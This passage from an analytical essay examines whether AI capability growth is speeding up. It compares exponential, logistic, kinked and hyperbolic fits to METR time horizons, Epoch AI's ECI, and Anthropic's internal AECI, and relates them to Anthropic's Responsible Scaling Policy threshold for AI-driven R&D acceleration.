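People who allowed for the faster recent trend still guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The November result is close to that 80th percentile.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as a product of two capabilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason, each following its own logistic curve:

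h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. A new technology can take over as the gains from an old one run out, so the product can look exponential as long as breakthroughs continue.

Their theorem about such products fits METR's record less well than it first appears to. The logarithm of a product of k equally spaced logistic curves rises at a rate that falls steadily from k to zero between the first and last inflection points. In METR's record, however, the rate rose in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that rise only because its reasoning term switches on for models trained to reason.

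The second forecast also implies a ceiling. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 7 hours in early July 2026. Reasoning is then about halfway to its own ceiling and the base curve is well past its inflection, so the horizon should level off at no more than roughly twice that, or 14 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is far above this. A ceiling above the current record remains possible, and another technology could be added to the product after each failed forecast. Later data can't test the model's general form until the model forecasts when breakthroughs will come.

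### Comparing models with people

AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario from April 2025, projected that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on tdo's page read its trend line as predicting an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against that prediction. Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026.

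*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, agrees that METR's own measure gives little support to such growth but argues that a different measure does. METR's human testers also failed at long tasks, completing 16-hour tasks only about 22 percent of the time, according to the curve fitted to their results. Their 50 percent horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. The essay therefore defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as the human testers.

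On the scale of log odds, both success curves are straight lines against the logarithm of task length, and the new horizon is where they cross. If a is the height of each line at a length of one minute and s is how steeply it falls with each doubling of task length, the crossing is at

log₂(horizon in minutes) = (a of model − a of humans)/(s of model − s of humans)

For humans, s is 0.38. GPT-5's two horizons imply an s of about 0.565, so its success curve crosses the human one at a task length of about 4.5 hours. At that length, GPT-5 and humans both succeed a little over a third of the time, and humans do better on longer tasks.

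When the two slopes become equal, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. The essay argues that models' slopes are approaching the human slope, so a hyperbolic curve with a finite end date is natural for this measure. For METR's 50 percent horizon to become infinite, the success rate would have to stop falling with task length, which is less plausible.

Model selection also seems to favor the hyperbolic curve on the human-relative measure. Using AICc and leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the essay gives that curve 99 percent of the weight and the exponential 1 percent. On METR's horizon, the hyperbolic curve gets 45 percent and the exponential 55 percent. In the points used for the earlier comparisons, the hyperbolic curve is ahead by about 9 on the human-relative measure and behind by 0.4 on METR's. Its fitted end date on the human-relative measure is September 2026 with METR's human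 results, December 2026 if people could really complete half of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they could complete 80 percent.

The essay also finds that the human-relative horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's. Much of that difference comes from the formula. If every model had GPT-5's slope, the same gains in ability would count about three times as much on the new measure, because they are divided by 0.185 (0.565 minus 0.38) instead of 0.565. That alone would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 2.2 months, but the horizon would still grow exponentially, so the hyperbolic claim depends on the slopes converging.

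A commenter objected that the slopes show no consistent trend, because they rise and fall from one release to the next in the commenter's list of OpenAI models. The essay's author replied that a regression on those models does find a trend towards the human slope (p ≈ 0.04), but acknowledged that the trend is noisy and became statistically significant across all companies only after Claude Opus 4.5. The commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from surprisingly poor performance on short tasks.

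The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the gap between its slope and the human one, and on how often people complete long tasks. The model's slope of 0.40 was close to the human 0.38, which put its horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released only days earlier, had a horizon of 440 minutes. If the gap between the slopes had been 0.04 instead of 0.02, with the heights unchanged, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would have been about 15 months. If people could complete half of 16-hour tasks, it would be 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same assumption. The essay warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally but counts the result as support for a hyperbolic trend.

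METR's research note gives two further reasons for doubt. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting made every success curve slightly too shallow, and the essay used Opus 4.5's slope from before the correction. METR also found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, as the commenter had suspected. METR tested about a dozen alternatives on task families left out of the fit, and the version with one slope for all AI models predicted best. With a common slope steeper than the human one, this measure does not reach infinity at any finite date.

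METR does not put much weight on the human results because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. This weakens the essay's estimated date more than its main argument, since better-paid testers would also become less reliable on longer tasks. The argument still requires measured human success rates on tasks that take days or weeks, but METR's human curve is based on tasks that take less than a day.

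### The end of the task suite

All of these arguments depend on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. METR's second suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Because it consistently failed so few long tasks, the results barely show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

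Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

A wide interval at the end of a record affects a curved trend more than a straight one, because the last few points largely determine the curvature. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, the doubling time between the two models was two and a half years, and growth would look as if it were nearing a ceiling. If it was 12 hours, the doubling time was two months. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 20 days, which would look like the start of hyperbolic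 growth. A fit that weights each model by the precision of its estimate would give Opus 4.6 about a third as much weight as a model whose horizon is known to within a factor of two.

Some of the errors also bias the estimates in the same direction. People's times for a task vary, so the tasks that appear longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated. METR's research note suggests that this raises the horizons of the most capable models but hardly affects those before Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on tasks that METR had made public, although Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them. The next table shows how each correction changes the apparent pace since GPT-5.

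| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | 2.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.6 months |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 3.4 months |
| Both corrections | 5 h 20 min | 4.9 months |

METR considers the noise correction very uncertain, but errors that grow towards the end of a record can make growth look faster than exponential, and here plausible corrections remove most of the upward bend. The logistic ceiling of 3.7 hours is still too low, since even the lowest corrected figure is well above it.

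The average growth rate is much more certain than whether the trend bends. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in human times as large as the difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but multiplying every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would affect it. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports.

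Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion, in how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This illustrates Lewis's objection that calling growth exponential requires a scale with equal units.

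The distortion did not produce METR's straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the result matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's method assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of time, so it partly avoids the flat stretch. But the relation may not stay straight for the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026. Steady progress in ability will look like a sudden acceleration in horizons if difficulty hardly rises between a day and a month of human work, or like an approaching ceiling if it rises more steeply.

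## Epoch's test of eight curves on later data

The competing trends in METR's record fit past results almost equally well. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI instead compared eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them.

### Measures and curves

Two of the study's four measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two as indices much like the ECI, but from answers to individual questions. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. The other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data. Some WeirdML questions give credit for guessing and some have a ceiling below 100 percent, so Epoch AI rescaled each score to put the guessing rate at 0 and the ceiling at 100 percent. For example, if guessing earns 10 percent and the ceiling is 70 percent,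 a raw score of 40 percent becomes 50 percent.

Epoch prepared each measure's data in four ways. The first keeps only scores that set a new record, and the second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turn the records into daily values, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records.

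Five of the eight curves are the straight line, the kink, the quadratic, the exponential and the hyperbola. The kink's date is fitted to the data, and a straight line replaces the kink if it has a better BIC. The sixth curve is a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p with p above 1, and the seventh is a line with a logarithmic term, y = a + t(b + c·ln t), whose slope rises ever more slowly. The eighth is the reasoning split, which fits one line to reasoning models and a separate line to all others.

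Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves to speed up but not slow down, and it included neither a logistic curve nor a plain jump. Epoch could therefore find an acceleration but could not compare it with an approaching ceiling or a one-off gain.

### One step of the test

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. In each round, it fitted every curve to the training window, calculated the root mean square error (RMSE) of the curve's forecasts over several periods, and then added one observation to the window. The best curve was the one with the lowest average error. The first windows end in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose six months as its main forecasting period in advance, as a compromise between looking far ahead and having enough later data to check the forecasts.

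Epoch AI published enough scores with a follow-up in September 2026 to work through one round of the test for the ECI. In this example, the window ends with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and holds 12 records. The first is GPT-3.5 from March 2022, whose score of 118.6 comes from the older analysis. Four models set new records in the six months after the window. The table gives forecasts from four of the study's curves and from a plain jump at 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

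| Curve | GPT-5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 147.9 | 149.0 | 149.6 | 151.1 | 4.4 |
| Plain jump | 147.8 | 148.4 | 148.7 | 149.5 | 5.3 |
| Kink | 154.2 | 156.2 | 157.3 | 160.0 | 3.3 |
| Quadratic | 154.8 | 157.4 | 158.8 | 162.5 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning split | 152.6 | 154.2 | 155.1 | 157.3 | 1.4 |
| Actual score | 150.3 | 153.1 | 155.1 | 156.2 | |

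The split's forecasts miss by 2.33, 1.18, 0.05 and 1.06 points, a root-mean-square error of 1.4. The next round adds GPT-5 Pro to the window and forecasts the four records from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5 Pro was a weak record, so adding it lowers the slope for reasoning models from 14.0 to 12.7 points a year, and the split's error falls to 1.1.

The plain jump does worst because it has the same slope in both eras, 5.4 points a year, which is far too low for the later one. The kink's later slope, 17.5 points a year, is too high because it includes the sudden gain at o1-mini and o1.

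### The results

The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had a one-off gain and a slope roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. The conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

On each of the three measures, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so the study could not determine a growth rate. Their forecasts soon diverge. When the curves are fitted to ECI records up to March 2026, the split predicts a frontier score of 182 at the start of 2028, the kink predicts 187 and the quadratic predicts 203.

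On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted later scores best. Epoch AI suggests the benchmark's conditions may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison of curves could easily miss a real break in the trend.

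WeirdML scores are also less sensitive to changes in capability than ARC-AGI scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should improve from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, but from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. The same amount of noise therefore hides more progress on WeirdML.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. That makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

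### Outside information or hindsight

In the ECI's frontier record, all models before the release of o1-mini on 12 September 2024 are non-reasoning models, and all from that date on are reasoning models. Splitting the record by type is therefore the same as splitting it by date, which makes the reasoning split a jump-and-kink model with its break fixed at that date. The two splits can differ only in data that include models below the frontier, such as GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released after o1.

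There is a good case for fixing the date at the release of o1-mini, which is known independently of the scores. A forecaster in August 2025 would have known which models reasoned at length, so forecasting GPT-5 Pro with this split requires no later information. Fixing the date also avoids the search over thousands of dates that made the evidence for the 2024 kink hard to weigh.

But the analysts chose this division in 2026, after seeing the acceleration. Epoch AI had already linked the acceleration to reasoning models in an earlier analysis of largely the same scores. In that analysis, searches that did not use the reasoning label put the break in April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for time horizons. A forecaster working at the time would have had to guess which of the many changes developers made between 2022 and 2025 would matter, and whether those would change the pace of progress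 or only the level of performance.

An analyst can measure the label's advantage by fitting two separate lines to the August 2025 window without it, dividing the data wherever the RSS is lowest. The best division falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, the same place as in the split, with an RSS of 14.7. A division between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits almost as well, at 15.4, but its forecasts miss by 3.3 points instead of 1.4. The label was therefore not essential by August 2025, but it settled the choice between two divisions that fit almost equally well. It seems legitimate as an input to a forecast.

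The label is weaker as an explanation. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began to use more computation to answer questions, more reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning, so the label could stand for any of these changes.

The non-reasoning models are a further reason for doubt. For its September follow-up, Epoch AI drew separate frontiers for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It counted all models up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and all later models as reasoning. The reasoning frontier rose by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier by 6. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning trend was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning trend, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

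The slope of 6 is low partly because it includes the pause between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A line through the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by 10.8 points a year. Compared with that line, reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast rather than 2.2 times, while the one-off gain hardly changes, at 4.9 points. The ECI therefore gives fairly good evidence that reasoning models brought a jump. It also shows faster progress, but much of the speed-up came before the first reasoning model and in non-reasoning models.

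### Few independent forecasts

The split's advantage extends beyond one window. Over the six windows that end with the records from o1 to GPT-5 Pro, its average error is 2.0 points, compared with 5.7 for the straight line. Those windows produce 20 forecasts but cover only nine models, because the six-month periods overlap. GPT-5, for example, is a target three times, so if it had been a poor model, the results of three windows would have been worse. The time from o1 to the last of the nine models is less than 15 months, long enough for only two separate six-month periods.

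Using several versions of the data does not help much with this. Epoch AI scored the first two versions both by release and by day, and the daily versions only by day, which gives six rankings for each measure and 24 in all. The rankings show that the result does not depend on how often developers release models, but they all cover the same few years and the same acceleration.

No curve could have forecast that acceleration from earlier scores. If the window ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it contains no reasoning models, so the split can only extend its non-reasoning line. That line, like the plain straight line, forecasts 130.2 for o1-mini and 131.3 for o1, which scored 136.6 and 142.7. Even after o1-mini came out, one result was not enough to determine a slope. With two results, the split gave a new pace of 23 points a year, and its forecasts for the next six months were off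 by 4.8 points.

A six-month forecast is also a poor test of whether progress will keep speeding up. Suppose two curves both match the latest score and are rising by 14 points a year at the end of the window. One continues at that rate, while the other's rate increases by 3 points a year every year. After h years they differ by ½·3·h² points, which is 0.4 points after six months and 6 points after two years. The 90 percent interval for a recent ECI score typically extends 2 or 3 points to either side, so the six-month difference is too small to detect.

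The curves in the worked round differ by much more than that because they had already diverged by the end of the window. On GPT-5's release date, the straight line was at 146.3, almost 4 points below GPT-5's actual score, and the quadratic was rising by 21 points a year. A curve does well on this test mostly by having the right level and slope at the end of the window. The split achieves this because its forecasts for reasoning models use no results from before September 2024. Fitting a line to recent results alone would have given most of the same advantage.

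### The leave-one-out check

To test how robust each ranking was, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with one observation removed at a time. For daily data, where removing a single day would make little difference, it removed a continuous tenth of the record instead. Epoch AI counted a curve among the best-performing fits if it beat the original winner in at least 5 percent of these reruns.

A record of 17 results allows only 17 reruns, so curves enter the set easily, since one reversal (5.9 percent of reruns) is enough. But the check is also too lenient on the winner, because each rerun keeps 16 of the 17 results and so cannot show how the ranking would change in a different history. Epoch AI therefore calls the technique approximate and does not treat its percentages as formal test results.

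A single result can still change a curve's error substantially. In the August 2025 round, removing GPT-3.5 cuts the straight line's error from 4.4 to 1.8 points and raises the quadratic's from 4.8 to 7.7. The split's error stays at 1.4 because its forecasts of reasoning models don't use GPT-3.5's result.

### Releases since April 2026

Later model releases test the curves on data that nobody could have tuned them to fit, but so far only the ECI has usable data of this kind. METR had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 by May 2026, and the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues report on in November are a different test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 170 in mathematics, but on a different index from the one in the April study.

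The next table shows the same curves fitted to the 17 ECI records from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released on 5 March 2026. The RMSE covers the two models that set records in the following six months. The last column shows each curve extended to the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Curve | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | RMSE | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
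| Line | 156.5 | 157.9 | 4.9 | 162.5 |
| Plain jump | 154.9 | 155.9 | 6.7 | 159.0 |
| Kink | 160.7 | 162.7 | 0.7 | 169.3 |
| Quadratic | 162.0 | 164.7 | 1.6 | 173.9 |
| Reasoning split | 159.4 | 161.1 | 1.9 | 166.7 |
| Actual score | 161.7 | 162.5 | | 174 |

The straight line and the plain jump again forecast far too little progress. The order of the other three has changed, and the kink now beats the split. That reversal means little because it rests on two results and differences of about a point, but the split's earlier lead over the kink rested on only a few more results.

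No model in the September data beat Claude Fable 5's record for the rest of the summer. By early September, Epoch AI's fitted reasoning trend was at 165.3, nearly 3 points above the record. Scoring by release ignores such a pause because it counts errors only when a model sets a new record, while scoring on the daily versions of the data counts the error on every day of the pause.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored well above the trend. The September trend gives 167.9 for its release date, with a 90 percent interval from about 164 to 174 for the next record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump in score notable but note that it is a single data point.

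The scale also changed between the forecast and the result. In September, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Claude Fable 5.1 was at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. In between, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the index. Bogaart and colleagues say the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

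The new method treats a perfect benchmark score as 99.9 percent because its equations do not allow 100. The logarithm of the odds is 6.9 at 99.9 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent, so the choice of cutoff could affect models that have mastered many tests. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the cutoff does affect the index.

If Claude Fable 5.2's score is inflated by the same 3 points as GPT-6 Astra's, it would have been about 171 on the September scale. That is inside the interval, and the kink's forecast of 169.3 would be the closest. The quadratic's forecast is almost exactly right if the published score of 174 is used instead.

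## Anthropic's models in 2026: a jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which it calls AECI. AECI combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's internal ones, so its points are not on the same scale as Epoch AI's. It also covers models that Anthropic has not released.

AECI scores rose along a nearly straight line until early 2026. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, an essay from that spring, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161. This gain of roughly 8 points took two months and would have taken about six at the earlier pace.

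Anthropic described the change as a kink and fitted it with two break dates. With the break at the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Only two records came after the first date, and only one, Mythos Preview, came after the second.

A jump would make the estimated slope depend on the break date in this way, because a kink model spreads a sudden gain over all the time since the break. A 6-point jump adds about 16 points a year to the slope if the break is set four and a half months before the jump, and 36 if it is set two months before. A single record after the break isn't enough to tell whether the pace has changed or only the level.

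### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including confidential data. The fit to AECI alone gives a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

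Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit. It therefore also excludes uncertainty in the break date, which can exceed a year, as it did for the 2024 kink.

The scale also matters, as it did for ImageNet. Depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, the AECI estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit about equally well.

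When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

### The case for a single step

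Judging by public models alone, Mythos Preview could be a single jump above an unchanged trend. The best evidence is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later. Anthropic had fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error of the scores. If all of Anthropic's research had sped up by April, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too.

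A jump also has a plausible mechanism. According to leaked information, Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. Moving to a larger tier brings a one-time gain, after which capability can keep rising at the old pace. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped much. The April essay concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

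Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was always sceptical of this reading but calls it valid for anyone who looks only at public models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, however. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it is not part of the frontier record, and it belongs to a different tier. It was also released too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether that model was speeding up research. A new model takes months to train, although Anthropic's staff had probably used Mythos Preview for some time before the announcement.

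### What the unreleased models add

METR's data include several models that were still internal, under labels such as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. One of them has since become public. METR (2026) identified "Model 3 Early" as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

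If Mythos Preview was only a jump, later models should have gained about 15 points a year from its higher level. With a step of 6 points, the slope fitted after the kink would then have fallen from about 29 points a year in April to about 22 in October, because the growing record would have spread the same step over more time. Instead, the fitted slope stayed at about 29, the figure that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives for METR's trend.

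The kink model for Anthropic with a break at Opus 4.5 therefore forecast the next half-year well, although it was based on two records. To explain all of the year's extra progress, a jump would have to be about 14 points, more than twice what Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview in April.

This is good evidence against a jump alone, but it isn't decisive. A slope of 22 points a year would be about 1.4 times the old one, just below METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 but well inside the range of its alternative analyses. The internal models are also not all independent. Model 2 and Model 3 Early share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

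Mowshowitz reports that the additional internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. This is a small change, but the later models matter more for the shape of the trend. According to Brinsa's account of METR's analysis, they made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

Epoch AI's public index gives some support for a steeper slope from outside the company. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's score rose at 27 points a year, or 20 if the later score is 3 points too high. Two results can't establish a trend, but neither rate suggests a return to 15 points a year.

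### Refits with a jump and a steeper slope

Ruling out a jump alone doesn't rule out a jump combined with a steeper slope. In November, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with several trend lines and posted the results on LessWrong. dprkay expected a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's researchers used the new model. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.

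If AI assistance caused the steeper slope, a change at Mythos Preview itself comes too early, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train its successor. dprkay notes that the first refit makes sense only if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5. A second refit puts the change of slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which raises the factor to 1.69.

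Without the Mythos models and most of the Sonnet models, the later slope is 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 points that dprkay gives for the Mythos trend. The table lists the slopes.

| Models and break | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in April, kink at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic in April, kink at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
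| METR, change in October 2025 | about 15 | about 29 | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | | | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump and new slope at Mythos | | | 1.63 |
| dprkay, new slope ten weeks later | | | 1.69 |
| dprkay, without Mythos models | | 34.8 | |

The slope of 34.8 can't last alongside a Mythos trend of 27 to 29, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. If the gap between the two groups was 4.8 points in April, as Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview suggest, it would close in seven to ten months. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training its Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models (distillation), which would let them catch up for a while. This only partly explains the slope, since Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos trend. But the steep climb weakens the argument from Opus 4.7, because the Opus models did not stay on the old line.

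The good match is little evidence for a separate jump, since adding one can only improve the fit, and METR's wide range of estimates suggests that the scores aren't enough to estimate many parameters reliably. The extra jump hardly matters for forecasting. If the slope after Mythos is 27 points a year, the frontier gains almost as much in the next year as under METR's kink (29 points), and much more than under a jump alone (about 15).

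dprkay's preferred account has a further twist. The pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is close to a smoothly accelerating curve. On that account, 29 points a year would be too low a forecast. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern may be noise, because the error bars are very large.

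### A threshold for the rate of progress

The difference between a jump and a lasting change of pace matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the policy's July 2026 version. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

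A jump doesn't meet the first condition in the same way as a steeper slope, because its effect on the average pace depends on the period measured. With a 6-point jump on top of a trend of 15 points a year, progress is 3.4 times as fast as usual over two months that include the jump, 1.8 times as fast over six months, 1.4 times over a year and 1.2 times over two years. If the slope doubles and stays doubled, progress is twice as fast over any period after the break.

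The baseline also matters. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was above METR's average, a factor of 1.9 against METR's baseline would be smaller against the policy's.

The second condition concerns what caused the acceleration, which the shape of the record can't establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

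nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offers a different cause for the same kink. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index came mostly from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, and Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, at different times. nostalgebraist asks why the later break should not be the same one-time change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year late.

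This is a serious alternative because it explains both breaks with one cause and does not depend on AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first break. It predicts a straight line at the new slope, whereas the slope could rise again if AI assistance is the main cause and keeps growing. One year of results at the new pace is too little to distinguish the two explanations, and the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for preferring AI assistance.

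### How much help a steeper slope requires

Cotra works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is only the square root of the speed-up in labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.

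Even that is not enough to keep the pace up, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. A fixed amount of AI help would raise the pace for a while, then leave progress at a higher level but close to its old slope, much like a rounded jump. A lasting change of slope requires help that keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates that the labour speed-up needed by now is tenfold.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average. That fits Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions. But in April, when staff reported about a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40-fold, which is well above 12-fold. The disagreement is about how much compute limits research, and it can't be settled with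 AECI scores.

### What Anthropic has said about the threshold

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

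Anthropic then warned in the filing for its public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment by colleagues at METR, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But the announcement is partly a forecast that the faster pace will last, so it can't serve as separate evidence for a kink.

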